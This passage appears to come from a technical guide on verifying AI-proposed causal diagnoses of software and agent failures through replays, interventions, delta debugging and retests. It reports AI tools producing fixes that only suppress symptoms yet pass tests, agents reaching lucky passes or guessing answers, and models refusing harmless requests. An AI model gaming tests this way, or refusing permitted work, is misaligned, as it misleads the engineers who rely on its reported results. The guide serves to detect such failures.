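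The recorder has to be running when the failure happens. If 5% of runs time out, the engineer would have to record 20 runs on average to catch one timeout. The service must also behave predictably between the recorded events. If several parts run at the same time and the recorder doesn't save the sequence in which they act, a replay may differ from the original. For example, it might not show that an order was waiting for another part to release a lock on the cache. Recording also slows a program slightly, which can make a failure that depends on timing disappear or become more common.

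Timeouts are also hard to reproduce because, if the recorder returns each saved database reply immediately, the reads take no time and the order that originally timed out will finish. The engineer can make the recorder add the original delays. But even a replay without a timeout could show which entries the eviction function removed and how many extra reads followed, which would confirm that the fault was active in the failing run.

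A replay alone can't show what would have happened without change 137. If the engineer removes the change, the service will cache different entries and make different requests, and the recorder has no saved replies for requests that the original run never made. From the first such request onwards, the service has to use a real database again, whose speed varies.

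## Changing only the suspected cause

A targeted intervention means changing only the suspected cause and checking whether the symptom changes. For the order service, the engineer builds the release without change 137, keeps the other 199 changes, and counts the timeouts. A log of the original runs can't directly show whether they would have passed without change 137, because every run included it.

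Cleve and Zeller (2000) conclude in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* that analysing a run can rule out a cause, but establishing one requires a test. The extra database reads in the engineer's logs would look the same whether change 137 or a machine restart had emptied the cache. A log can still make an experiment unnecessary, for example by showing that the eviction function never ran.

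### An experiment on change 137

Suppose the engineer can do 200 runs of each version. At the usual rate of 5%, about 10 in 200 will time out. Before starting, the engineer writes down that if the agent is right, almost no runs should time out without change 137. Without a written prediction, a weak result is easy to reinterpret. If 6 runs time out instead of 10, the agent may call this a partial success, although a difference that small could easily be luck. If none time out, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of 200 passes in a row at the old rate is about 1 in 30,000.

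The engineer then puts change 137 back to see whether the timeouts return. This matters because building a new version also restarts the service with an empty cache. If the cache takes days to fill, any rebuild will stop the timeouts for a while, whatever the engineer removed.

A control tests for the same problem. The engineer removes another change of about the same size that should not affect timeouts, such as change 41, which altered the receipt layout. The table gives the expected number of timeouts in 200 runs under three explanations.

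| Version | Change 137 is the cause | Any rebuild stops the timeouts for a while | The test machines are slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, not rebuilt | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Without change 137 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Change 137 put back | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Without change 41 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The engineer should alternate between versions instead of finishing one before starting the next. Otherwise the test machines might speed up halfway through and make the later versions look better.

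Nobody understands the order service well enough to be sure that change 41 is irrelevant. If removing it also stops the timeouts, either the experiment has a flaw or change 41 contributes to the failure, and the engineer would want to know about either one.

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) uses a similar design to find out why AI agents fail at long security tasks. Each task runs in three conditions: unaltered, with a message that should remove the suspected obstacle, and with a placebo message at the same moment. The researchers also record whether each run reached the point where the message was due and whether the agent received it. A run that fails before that point is not evidence against the diagnosis.

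So far, the experiment tests only whether change 137 causes the timeouts. The agent also claimed that the change causes them by removing items from the cache early, which forces extra reads. To test this, the engineer should count removals and reads in every version. If the timeouts stop without change 137 but the number of reads stays about the same, the agent has probably identified the right change but misunderstood how it causes the timeouts. The change may also lock the cache, as in the earlier example.

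The engineer can also test the mechanism directly by running the version without change 137 and deleting the same cache entries by hand at the same moments. If the timeouts return, the deletions are enough to cause them without the rest of the change.

### Delta debugging

Sometimes nobody has named a suspect, or several changes may be acting together. Delta debugging is a method that automates the search by running many interventions. Cleve and Zeller's version needs a list of differences between a version that passes and one that fails, and shortens the list for as long as the failure persists:

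1. Split the remaining changes into groups, starting with two.
2. Test each group alone. If a group fails, keep only that group and return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the rest still fails, discard the group that was left out and repeat from step 2 with the remaining groups.
4. If everything passes, split the changes into twice as many groups and return to step 2.
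5. Stop when every group is a single change and leaving out any of them makes the failure disappear.

Suppose a release has eight changes, and the service fails only if it includes both change 3 and change 6. The method would proceed like this, skipping any version it has already tested:

| Remaining changes | Versions tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 1–4; 5–8 | Both pass, so split into four groups |
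| 1 to 8 | 1–2; 3–4; 5–6; 7–8 | All pass, so start leaving groups out |
| 1 to 8 | 3–8 | Fails, so discard 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 8 | 3, 4, 7, 8; then 3–6 | The first passes and the second fails, so discard 7 and 8 |
| 3 to 6 | 3; 4; 5; 6 | All pass |
| 3 to 6 | 4, 5, 6; then 3, 5, 6 | The first passes and the second fails, so discard 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3, 6 | Fails, so discard 5 |
| 3, 6 | None, since each has already passed alone | Stop |

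This takes 16 tests. Cleve and Zeller call the result 1-minimal, which means that leaving out any single change makes the failure disappear. A smaller set of changes might still produce the failure, but finding it would require leaving out two changes at once.

For n changes, the method needs about log₂ n tests in the best case and n² + 3n in the worst, so 200 changes could take anywhere from 8 tests to 40,600. It can skip some tests if every part of a passing version would also pass. In the example, it could skip testing changes 1 and 2 after changes 1 to 4 had passed together, and 8 tests would be enough. This assumption fails when one change hides the effect of another. *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* (2025) presents a method that estimates how well the assumption holds as the search proceeds and uses the estimate to decide which tests to skip.

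Cleve and Zeller tried delta debugging on a 178,000-line change to the debugger GDB, split into 8,721 small edits. Most combinations of edits did not produce a working program, so nearly all tests were inconclusive. The method still found the one edit that caused the failure in 470 tests, which took about a day of computing. When the researchers grouped the edits by function, it needed only 97 tests.

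The same method can shorten an input that makes a program fail. Cleve and Zeller reduced a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser from 896 lines to one. *DDOR* (2026) applies the method to language models that refuse harmless requests, to find the smallest part of a prompt that triggers the refusal. Both uses require only a way to tell whether the failure occurred.

*SEDCoT* (2026) points out, however, that a pass/fail test doesn't show why a program failed, so the method may replace the original failure with a different one. For the order service, suppose the test counts any timeout as a failure. If a version without change 137 times out because of a slow network, the method will discard change 137. An accidental pass does less damage. It may leave a harmless change on the list, but it can't remove a change that caused the failure, because the method discards a change only after a version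 without it fails.

### DoVer

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an automatic debugger that tests its own diagnoses through interventions. It debugs teams of AI agents that finish a task without crashing but give a wrong answer. Most of the experiments used Magentic-One, a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, makes a plan and instructs the others, including a web-browsing agent called WebSurfer.

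DoVer, short for "do-then-verify", works in four stages:

1. Split the log into trials. Agents that get stuck often make a new plan, so a trial runs from one plan to the next. A language model finds the planning steps.
2. Propose a hypothesis for each trial. A model names the agent and step at fault and gives a reason.
3. Write an edit that should correct the fault. It changes either the orchestrator's plan or its instruction to another agent.
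4. Restore the saved state at the suspected step, make the edit, and let the agents continue from there.

Ma and colleagues ran each edited trial three times, because the agents don't behave identically every time. For questions that came with a human-written solution, a model also extracted up to five milestones and checked how many the agents had reached. The verdict on each hypothesis followed these rules:

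| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
| Validated | At least two of the three runs succeed |
| Partially validated | Fewer than two succeed, but in at least two the agents carry out the edit and get about one milestone (20%) further than before |
| Refuted | Fewer than two succeed, and in at least two the agents carry out the edit without getting that much further |
| Inconclusive | Anything else, often because the agents did not carry out the edit |

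The test questions came from two benchmarks of research tasks, GAIA and AssistantBench. Ma and colleagues took some of the questions from Who&When, a collection of failed runs in which people had labelled the agent and step at fault. They reran the tasks to get failures they could replay.

| Questions | Trials | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW-AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
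| WW-GAIA | 99 | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Other GAIA questions, easiest level | 63 | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On WW-GAIA, DoVer refuted 21 hypotheses and validated only 16. A debugger that only read the logs would have presented all 99 as diagnoses.

One refuted hypothesis came from a task in which the agents had to find out which Tri-Rail train carried the most passengers on 27 May 2019 and when it was due in Pompano Beach. DoVer blamed WebSurfer for failing to find a data file and told it to open the file. WebSurfer did, but the agents still failed. WebSurfer had already opened that file in the original run, so a careful reader of the log could have rejected the diagnosis without an experiment.

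In one inconclusive case, DoVer instructed WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a paper. WebSurfer had no action for jumping to the bottom, so it scrolled down only one page. Ma and colleagues later added that action and improved WebSurfer's handling of PDF files. DoVer could then solve this case and two others that had been inconclusive. An inconclusive verdict can therefore reveal a missing ability, even though it leaves the original hypothesis undecided.

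### Doubtful labels

Ma and colleagues used interventions partly because they distrusted the human labels in Who&When. When they reviewed the 29 GAIA cases, they judged 14 of the labels uncertain, some for more than one reason. In 9 of these cases, the agents had tried several approaches and made a different mistake in each, so no single step was clearly to blame. In 5, the orchestrator and another agent shared the blame, and in 7, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step.

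The uncertainty affects how good a diagnoser appears to be. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the cases the reviewers considered certain, but only 7% of the uncertain ones. The older GPT-4o agreed in 44% and 24%. Ma and colleagues became suspicious of the labels while comparing them with the models' answers, which may have made them more willing to doubt labels the models disagreed with. But the original annotators had also reported uncertainty about 15% to 30% of cases.

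An intervention doesn't require a label for the faulty step, which shortens the chain of checkers described in the first section, but DoVer still relies on a model's judgement. GPT-5 decided whether the agents had carried out each edit and how many milestones they had reached. If it wrongly decided that the agents had carried out an edit, DoVer could refute a correct hypothesis. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that using an AI judge may introduce bias.

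A "validated" verdict requires only that two runs succeed, so it doesn't rely on that judge. However, the model that wrote the edits had access to the correct answer, so an edit might have helped the agents reach it even if the diagnosis was wrong. Ma and colleagues also report no comparison with unedited reruns, some of which may have succeeded by chance. They tried two methods that asked the agents to reconsider after finishing, and neither rescued any of the 26 failed WW-GAIA cases, but those methods didn't restart the agents from the middle of the task.

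A fairer comparison would restart the agents from the same point with and without the edit. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called ReplayRCA, which restores a saved state and compares a changed action with a repetition of the original one. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a suspected step from the same model and measures how much the distribution of outcomes shifts, so no one has to write a helpful edit.

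A "refuted" verdict can also be wrong because correcting one error often won't rescue a run if the agent is likely to make another soon afterwards. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. The researchers restarted 144 failed tasks just before the step that people had identified as the root cause, and gave the agent a diagnosis. With their full method, the agent corrected the original error in 67 cases but then made a new critical error in 43 of them. Even with the human annotators' diagnosis, it completed only 32% of the tasks.

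### Swapping activations inside a model

When the AI-built system is a neural network, researchers can change its internal calculations. The numbers a network computes on the way to an answer are called its activations. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run into another and measure how the answer changes.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses patching to investigate why telling a language model not to use a word can backfire. The model processes each prompt with and without the instruction. The researchers then rerun the prompt with the instruction, but replace one layer's activations with those from the run without it. If this changes the probability of the forbidden word, the layer plays some part in the behaviour. They also check that patching nothing leaves the probability exactly the same, so any change must come from the patch and not the software that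 applies it.

Patching can add a component's normal activations to a disrupted run or remove them from a normal one, and the two methods can give very different results. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-2 small, an old language model, completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", where the right next word is "Anna". The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. The researchers' comparison run used prompts in which no name was repeated.

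Adding one head's normal activations to the comparison run raised the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by 2.58, but removing them from the normal run lowered it by only 0.29. Among the 144 heads, this one ranked first in importance by the first measure but twelfth by the second, because it contributes much less when the rest of the model is also working normally.

The same distinction is useful for the order service. The engineer can remove change 137 from the new release or add it alone to the old one, and the pair of results shows how it acts:

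| How the timeouts arise | Remove change 137 from the new release | Add change 137 to the old release |
|---|---|---|
| Change 137 is enough, and nothing else is | Timeouts stop | Timeouts start |
| Either change 137 or change 52 is enough | Timeouts continue | Timeouts start |
| Changes 137 and 52 must combine | Timeouts stop | No timeouts |

In the second row, an engineer who only removed change 137 would miss that it was a cause. Backup paths in neural networks hide true causes in much the same way. Earlier researchers found some of GPT-2's backup heads only by switching off whole groups of heads, guided by ideas about what each group did. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured one backup head whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were off.

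Patching heads one at a time also leaves some of their interactions untested. Patching a head might shift a model's preference by 0.5 on its own, but by a different amount after an earlier head has changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) calculates how much single patches can miss in a simplified case. If the output depends on two heads through a formula with terms up to the third degree, the formula has 10 unknown coefficients, but single patches provide only 7 independent constraints. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients and only 16 constraints. Patching several heads together can supply the missing constraints.

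When Kadu and colleagues patched both components together, the interaction they expected was more than ten times as visible, by their measure, in 171 of 185 runs on three real models. But when they directly tested two connected heads in GPT-2 small, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by a median of only 2.6%.

### The right answer through the wrong mechanism

A patch can also put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose two activations normally form points within a circle of radius 1. If a researcher takes the first number from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), the patched point is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that several common methods produce unusual states like this. These states are harmless if the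 difference doesn't affect later layers, but they can also activate a pathway the network doesn't normally use. The patch may then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The researchers then used a common search method to find activations that controlled whether a model chose "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81% to 100% of the search's successful patches relied mainly on those pathways. Someone who looked only at the success rate would have identified a mechanism the model never used on ordinary prompts.

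Planted pathways can't show how often patches succeed through the wrong mechanism naturally. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found signs of this in at most 0.8% of successful patches with standard methods. With a more restricted search in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was about 30% on a grammar task. Liu and Chen's check caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the planted pathways pushed individual activations outside their normal range, but under 3% when only the combination of activations was unusual. The low rate with standard methods therefore suggests that the first kind of pathway is rare in unmodified models, but the check could have missed most cases of the second.

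One successful patch is therefore weak evidence for a claimed mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends looking for a pattern in which patching a component restores the behaviour, disabling the component destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves the behaviour, and the effect also appears on new examples. It also recommends control patches of unrelated states, which serve the same purpose as removing change 41.

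### Edits that change several things

The engineer may mean to change one thing but change several. If change 137 also locks the cache, reverting it tests the lock and the early removals together. The engineer can test them separately by splitting the change into smaller edits, as Cleve and Zeller did with GDB, if the service still runs with only some of those edits.

Other changes may also depend on the suspected change. If change 150 calls a function that change 137 introduced, the engineer can't remove 137 without removing or rewriting 150, so the experiment tests both changes together. The engineer might separate their effects by putting back only change 150, with a simple substitute for the missing function, but the substitute is new code that could itself cause or prevent timeouts.

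The effects of edits to an agent's instructions are even harder to isolate. Suppose an agent searches the wrong website, and a debugger tells it to use a better one and report the date of each result. If the agent then succeeds, the better website may have helped, or the request for dates may have made the agent read more carefully. The debugger could test each half of the instruction separately, but any change in wording can affect a language model's behavior in more ways than the one intended.

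### Systems that nobody can safely alter

The engineer can experiment freely on test machines with invented orders. If the timeouts occur only in the live shop, an experiment might lose real orders, and restoring the fault to see if the timeouts return would be hard to justify. Replaying an agent's run could also resend its emails or repeat its purchases.

One alternative is to predict what an intervention would have done. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a tool that repairs failed agent runs. The tool reruns the edited version for mathematics and programming problems, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict the outcome. In the web browsing case, nobody has observed the run without the fault, so the engineer must again trust a model's judgement.

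Another approach is to fit equations to past measurements and intervene on the equations. Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues do this for cloud services in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions* (2025). They look for a part that behaves abnormally while the parts that influence it behave normally. It must also be true that the symptom would have disappeared if that part had behaved as usual. They call this the fix condition, and it is the but-for test applied to a model of the system.

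Such equations are least reliable for the failures that engineers most want to explain. Suppose that orders normally need 1 to 5 database reads, which take 0.2 seconds each, and that an order times out if its reads take more than 10 seconds. Then an order needs 40 reads, the database becomes overloaded, and the reads take 20 seconds. The equation was fitted to data that included no overloads, so it predicts 8 seconds and leaves the other 12 unexplained.

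The usual method attributes those 12 seconds to something else, such as a slow network, and assumes they would have occurred anyway. It therefore predicts 1 + 12 = 13 seconds with 5 reads, which wrongly implies that reducing the reads would not have prevented the timeout. Nagalapatti and colleagues instead add an unexplained delay typical of normal days. If that delay is 0.1 seconds, the prediction is 1.1 seconds, and the extra reads meet the fix condition.

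The method would be wrong if a slow network really had added 12 seconds. It works best when unexplained delays are normally small and steady, and it needs a correct map of which parts influence which others. Engineers can often derive this map for a cloud service from records of which programs call one another, but a missing connection could hide the true cause without producing a visible error. The method outperformed nine existing ones on simulated systems and the PetShop benchmark.

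## Fixing the system and testing it again

The most common argument for a diagnosis is that the failure stopped after engineers applied the fix. Suppose the engineer applies the agent's one-line fix to the eviction function and runs the order service's tests 59 times without a timeout. If each run still had the old 5% chance of a timeout, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing no timeouts in 59 runs. Even so, the result shows only that the agent has produced a plausible fix, meaning a change that passes the available tests whether or not it removes the cause.

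### Four explanations for a successful retest

A fix can pass a retest for any of these reasons:

- The fix removed the cause. The eviction function now keeps the entries that the service is about to need.
- The fix suppressed the symptom. For example, it raised the time limit from 10 seconds to 30, so an order that takes 12 seconds no longer counts as a timeout.
- The failure stayed away by chance. The fix did nothing, and 59 runs happened to pass.
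- The tests can't detect the failure. The function now removes needed entries only when the shop has more than 5,000 products, and the test catalogue has 200.

The table shows how much the engineer learns from the retest, using made-up starting probabilities.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of 59 passes | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fix removed the cause | 50% | 100% | 70% |
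| The fix suppressed the symptom | 15% | 100% | 21% |
| The tests can't detect the failure | 5% | 100% | 7% |
| The fix did nothing | 30% | 5% | 2% |

The retest nearly rules out the possibility that the runs passed by luck. But before the retest, the fix was a little over three times as likely to have removed the cause as to have suppressed the symptom, and that ratio stays the same afterwards because all 59 runs would pass in either case. More runs hardly help, and even after 1,000 passes the engineer should be only 71% confident that the fix removed the cause.

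Some fixes hide a symptom less obviously than a longer time limit does. If the service quietly retries every failed order once, both attempts will time out in only 0.25% of runs, assuming the attempts are independent. This version has an 86% chance of passing 59 runs, but the eviction function still has the same fault, and the retries put more load on the database.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a real case of suppression in SymPy, a mathematics library for Python. SymPy doesn't allow two-dimensional points with imaginary coordinates. A user found that it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. In that mode, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part always returned something that Python treats as true, so SymPy always detected an imaginary coordinate.

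An AI tool called CodeStory fixed this by skipping the check whenever evaluation was off. Ordinary points worked and the tests passed, but SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates too. The project's developers had corrected the check instead. Rerunning the same tests would never reveal the difference between the two fixes, but trying to create a point with an imaginary coordinate would.

Suppressing a symptom can still be the right thing to do. If customers are losing orders tonight, a longer time limit may be the best available response, but it isn't evidence that the agent was right about the cache.

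### Repairs that are only reruns

Chance is a bigger problem when the failing system is a team of AI agents, because a second attempt at the same task may go differently even if nobody has changed anything. Many methods for repairing such teams give the agents some advice and restart the whole task. If the new attempt succeeds, the advice may have helped, or the agents may just have been luckier.

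Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, the recording tool described earlier, to tell these apart. They gave three systems, AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One, 200 web tasks, which included finding information on websites and changing records there. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed and left complete records, which make up the SymFail dataset. Three people independently marked the earliest step in each failure where a correction seemed possible, and a fourth reviewed their choices. All three chose the same step in 74% of failures, and at least two agreed in 96%.

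SymTrace's replays, which held the steps before the marked one fixed, reproduced the original failure in 80.78% of attempts, compared with 67.97% for complete reruns. Replay's advantage was about 10 percentage points in the 71% of cases where it held only two or three steps fixed, but 26 points where it held at least nine fixed.

In almost a third of complete reruns, the original failure did not come back, although nobody had fixed anything. The agents usually failed in some other way instead, and only 6.90% of the tasks succeeded in any of up to three blind reruns. Someone who checks only for the original failure could therefore conclude that a fix worked when it didn't.

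The researchers compared blind reruns with five other ways of repairing the same 536 failures:

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with an edit at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay with an edit at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Complete rerun with another agent's criticism | 3 | 3.73% |
| Complete rerun after the agents reflect on their answer | 3 | 4.29% |
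| Complete rerun without any guidance | 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay with an edit guided by symptoms | 1 | 20.15% |

Criticism and reflection did no better than simply trying again. An engineer who tested only reflection would have seen 23 failed runs succeed and might have credited the advice.

For the guided edit, fixed rules and a language model checked each step for four problems: breaking one of the task's requirements, repeating work without progress, ignoring an error, and acting inconsistently with the plan. When a step looked suspicious enough, SymTrace rebuilt the run up to that point and added an instruction suited to the problem. One guided attempt repaired almost three times as many failures as three blind reruns, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

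However, the guided method chose both the step and the instruction, and Luan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much each choice contributed. They also note that a repair based on a visible symptom can succeed even when the root cause remains unknown. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the rates may differ for other models.

The researchers also reran 54 executions three times each, all of which had succeeded the first time. Of these 162 reruns, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 executions failed at least once. If a task succeeds half the time, three attempts after a useless fix will include at least one success 87.5% of the time. Under a stricter rule such as DoVer's, which requires two successes in three runs, a useless fix for that task would still pass half the time.

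A rerun can also count as a success when the underlying problem remains. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The pages that the CrewAI agents retrieved didn't contain the weather records. After reflection or criticism, the agents reported that they couldn't determine the answer, and the benchmark counted both attempts as failures. In a blind rerun, they answered 30%, but said they had relied on general historical patterns. The benchmark counted this guess as a repair because it matched the accepted answer, even though the agents still hadn't found the records.

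### Trying one fix after another

An engineer with a coding agent rarely tests just one fix. If the timeouts continue, the agent can propose another fix within minutes and keep proposing more all afternoon.

Suppose the agent tries ten useless fixes on the order service and tests each with 59 runs. Each fix has a 4.8% chance of passing all 59. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − (1 − 0.048)<sup>10</sup>, or about 39%. With 50 useless fixes, it is about 92%. The agent would then truthfully report that a fix had passed 59 runs in a row, even though the fix was useless.

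The engineer can ask for more runs of every fix. Each of ten useless fixes would have to pass 103 runs to keep the chance of any false success at 5%. It usually takes fewer runs to retest only the successful fix, with a second set of 59. A useless fix has a 4.8% chance of passing each set, so the chance that any of the ten passes both is about 2.3%. Either way, the engineer has to know how many fixes the agent tried.

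This calculation accounts only for luck. A longer search also gives the agent more chances to find a fix that only suppresses the symptom, and extra runs won't reveal that. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of two older repair tools, SPR and Prophet, in which wrong fixes that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When a tool stopped at an early passing fix, it found fewer correct fixes if it was allowed to consider more kinds of fix.

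The record of an agent's work can show whether it searched like this. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) scored how coding agents had reached their fixes, using runs of the OpenHands agent with eight models on real issues from Python projects. To score a run, the tool merges the other successful runs on the same task into a map of routes that worked. The score depends on how well the run matches those routes and whether it moves sensibly from reading the code to editing and testing it.

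Of 1,136 runs that passed the tests, Sahoo and colleagues classed 122, or 10.7%, as "Lucky Passes". In these, the agent had retried blindly, undone its own progress, skipped verification or worked in a muddled order. The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models. They classed another 20.2% of the passing runs as ideal and the remaining runs as solid but imperfect.

A fix can be correct even if the process behind it was weak. AgentLens accepts a passing test result without checking whether the fix is correct. A sound but unusual investigation might score badly because few other agents worked that way. The 10.7% also depends on the researchers' cutoff of 47 points out of 100.

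Even so, a passing test is stronger evidence for an agent's diagnosis if the agent predicted the result before making the fix. When the agent blames the eviction function and predicts that one edit will stop the timeouts, trying the edit could show that the diagnosis is wrong. An agent that instead edits the code until the timeouts stop, and then writes an explanation, will produce one that fits the result whether or not it is correct.

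### How often passing fixes are wrong

Wang, Pradel and Liu measured how often fixes pass the tests without being correct. They examined fixes from three AI tools on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects. The benchmark accepts a fix if it passes the test files that the developers changed when they resolved the issue. When the researchers also ran the projects' other tests, they found that 7.8% of the accepted fixes had broken something.

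The researchers then looked for less obvious faults with a tool called PatchDiff. It gives a language model the AI's fix and the developers' fix, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To exclude tests with unreliable results, PatchDiff runs each one 20 times on both versions. It found that 29.6% of the accepted fixes behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Running all the developers' tests would have missed about 83% of these.

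Different behaviour isn't necessarily wrong, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 of these fixes:

| Verdict | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Wrong: resolves the issue but breaks something else | 11 |
| Wrong: resolves only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: makes an unrelated harmful change | 3 |
| Wrong: contains a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Undecided | 51 |

Wang and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that about 11% of all accepted fixes were certainly wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since they left two-thirds of the sample undecided, often because it was unclear from the written issues what should happen where the two fixes differed. The engineer would have the same trouble if the only requirement for the order service were "Orders shouldn't time out", because a fix that abandons slow orders after nine seconds would meet it.

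The tools in that study are now old, but later work has also found many wrong fixes that pass the tests. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the benchmark's tests in two stages. It first adds tests for code that a fix affects but the existing tests never run. It then writes deliberately wrong fixes that pass the tests, and adds tests to reject them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the fixes that had passed.

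In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an AI auditor took each passing fix and tried to write a test that it would fail but the developers' fix would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of the fixes. The researchers treat such a test as evidence that a fix is wrong, but the undecided cases in PatchDiff's sample suggest that some of these fixes may differ from the developers' fix without being wrong.

METR, which evaluates AI models, asked software maintainers to review fixes that AI agents had written between mid-2024 and late 2025. *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions. According to The Decoder, four experienced developers reviewed 296 contributions, and many of the rejections were for functional errors, meaning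 the agent hadn't fixed the underlying problem. METR cautions that, unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

Tests can also reject a correct fix. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to validate one specific change, so the tests may be too strict for any other solution. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for tests that required more than the written issue did. The researchers loosened the suspect requirements and regraded fixes that had failed. Between 64% and 72% of the regraded fixes then passed, compared with 32% on tasks whose tests had looked fine. Loosening any test will let some fixes through, but the gap suggests that many of the original failures were due to overly strict tests rather than faulty fixes. A failed retest therefore doesn't prove that the agent's diagnosis was wrong.

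Sometimes the fault is in the software that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues describe early experiments in which a repair tool modified the PHP interpreter, the program that runs code written in the PHP programming language. But the modified interpreter was also used to help determine whether its own tests had passed. An audit of these and other archived fixes found that some didn't pass the intended tests.

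### A fault that stayed hidden for three months

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365 customers around the world lost access to their email, many of them for about a day. Microsoft traced the outage to a change it had made in July. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that the company insisted AI was not to blame. The case is still relevant because a long period without trouble misled people about ordinary software too.

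*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) describes, from the company's preliminary account, a Windows fix that passed load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without a problem. The fix was for Microsoft's gateway servers, which handle connections to Exchange Online, its email service, and to many other services. Under heavy load, the fix could make parts of a Windows process compete for the same lock until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores.

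Anyone who retested in July, August or September would have seen the servers working normally. Repeating the load tests a thousand times on the weaker machines would probably have added nothing. The engineer's 59 runs have the same limitation if the order service's test machines are smaller than the shop's real ones.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), published on 20 November, says that reduced capacity, a shift of Teams traffic to the same gateways, and peak traffic in North America together triggered the defect. It says this combination was within normal limits and would not have caused a disruption without the defect. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to another, which then failed too. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours.

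In its preliminary report, published on 15 November, Microsoft attributed the missing capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated fault the day before. Within five days, it had changed that explanation to planned maintenance in its final report. The correction doesn't affect the main diagnosis, but it shows that even an explanation published by the system's owner can contain a mistake.

The recovery provides some evidence for that diagnosis. When engineers only restarted servers, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again at once. The servers recovered after engineers restored the earlier Windows code. However, that rollout began at 7:20 a.m. UTC on Friday, according to Office Watch, which is the middle of the night in North America. Peak North American traffic was one of the three triggers, so the servers were handling less traffic than when they failed. Email kept working once North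 American offices opened, which is better evidence, although the missing capacity may also have been back by then.

### Making a retest informative

Whoever proposed the diagnosis should write down what the fix will change before anyone applies it. "The timeouts will stop" is a weak prediction, because a longer time limit would also make it true. The agent's account of the order service supports stronger predictions. After the fix, the eviction function should stop removing entries that the service is about to need. The number of database reads per order should fall to its level before the release. Every order should finish about as quickly as it used to. The engineer can check this by recording how long each order takes, instead of only whether it passed. If the fix only raised the time limit, about 5% of runs would still include an order that takes more than 10 seconds.

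The engineer also needs tests that the agent fixing the system did not write and has not seen. Wu and colleagues recommend separating the checks that guided the search for a fix from the evidence collected afterward. The results of the held-back tests must stay hidden from the agent, as well as their contents. If the agent learns that its fix failed a hidden test and tries again, that test has become part of the search, and the engineer needs a new one for the final check.

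Hiding a test doesn't make it fully independent if the same model wrote both the fix and the test, because both may contain the same misreading, as with the ten-second reservations. Someone at the shop who knows how long a reservation should last could write a better test without reading any code.

The engineer can also check whether the tests tell correct fixes from incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) evaluates AI-written tests this way, as well as by whether they reproduce the original failure. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) does something similar with the tests it uses to train coding agents. For each issue, a language model wrote plausible but wrong fixes, including shortcuts that removed only the reported symptom, and correct fixes that differed from the developers' own. The researchers ran the tests on both kinds. They rejected 30.0% of the sets of tests for accepting wrong fixes and 17.6% for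 refusing correct ones.

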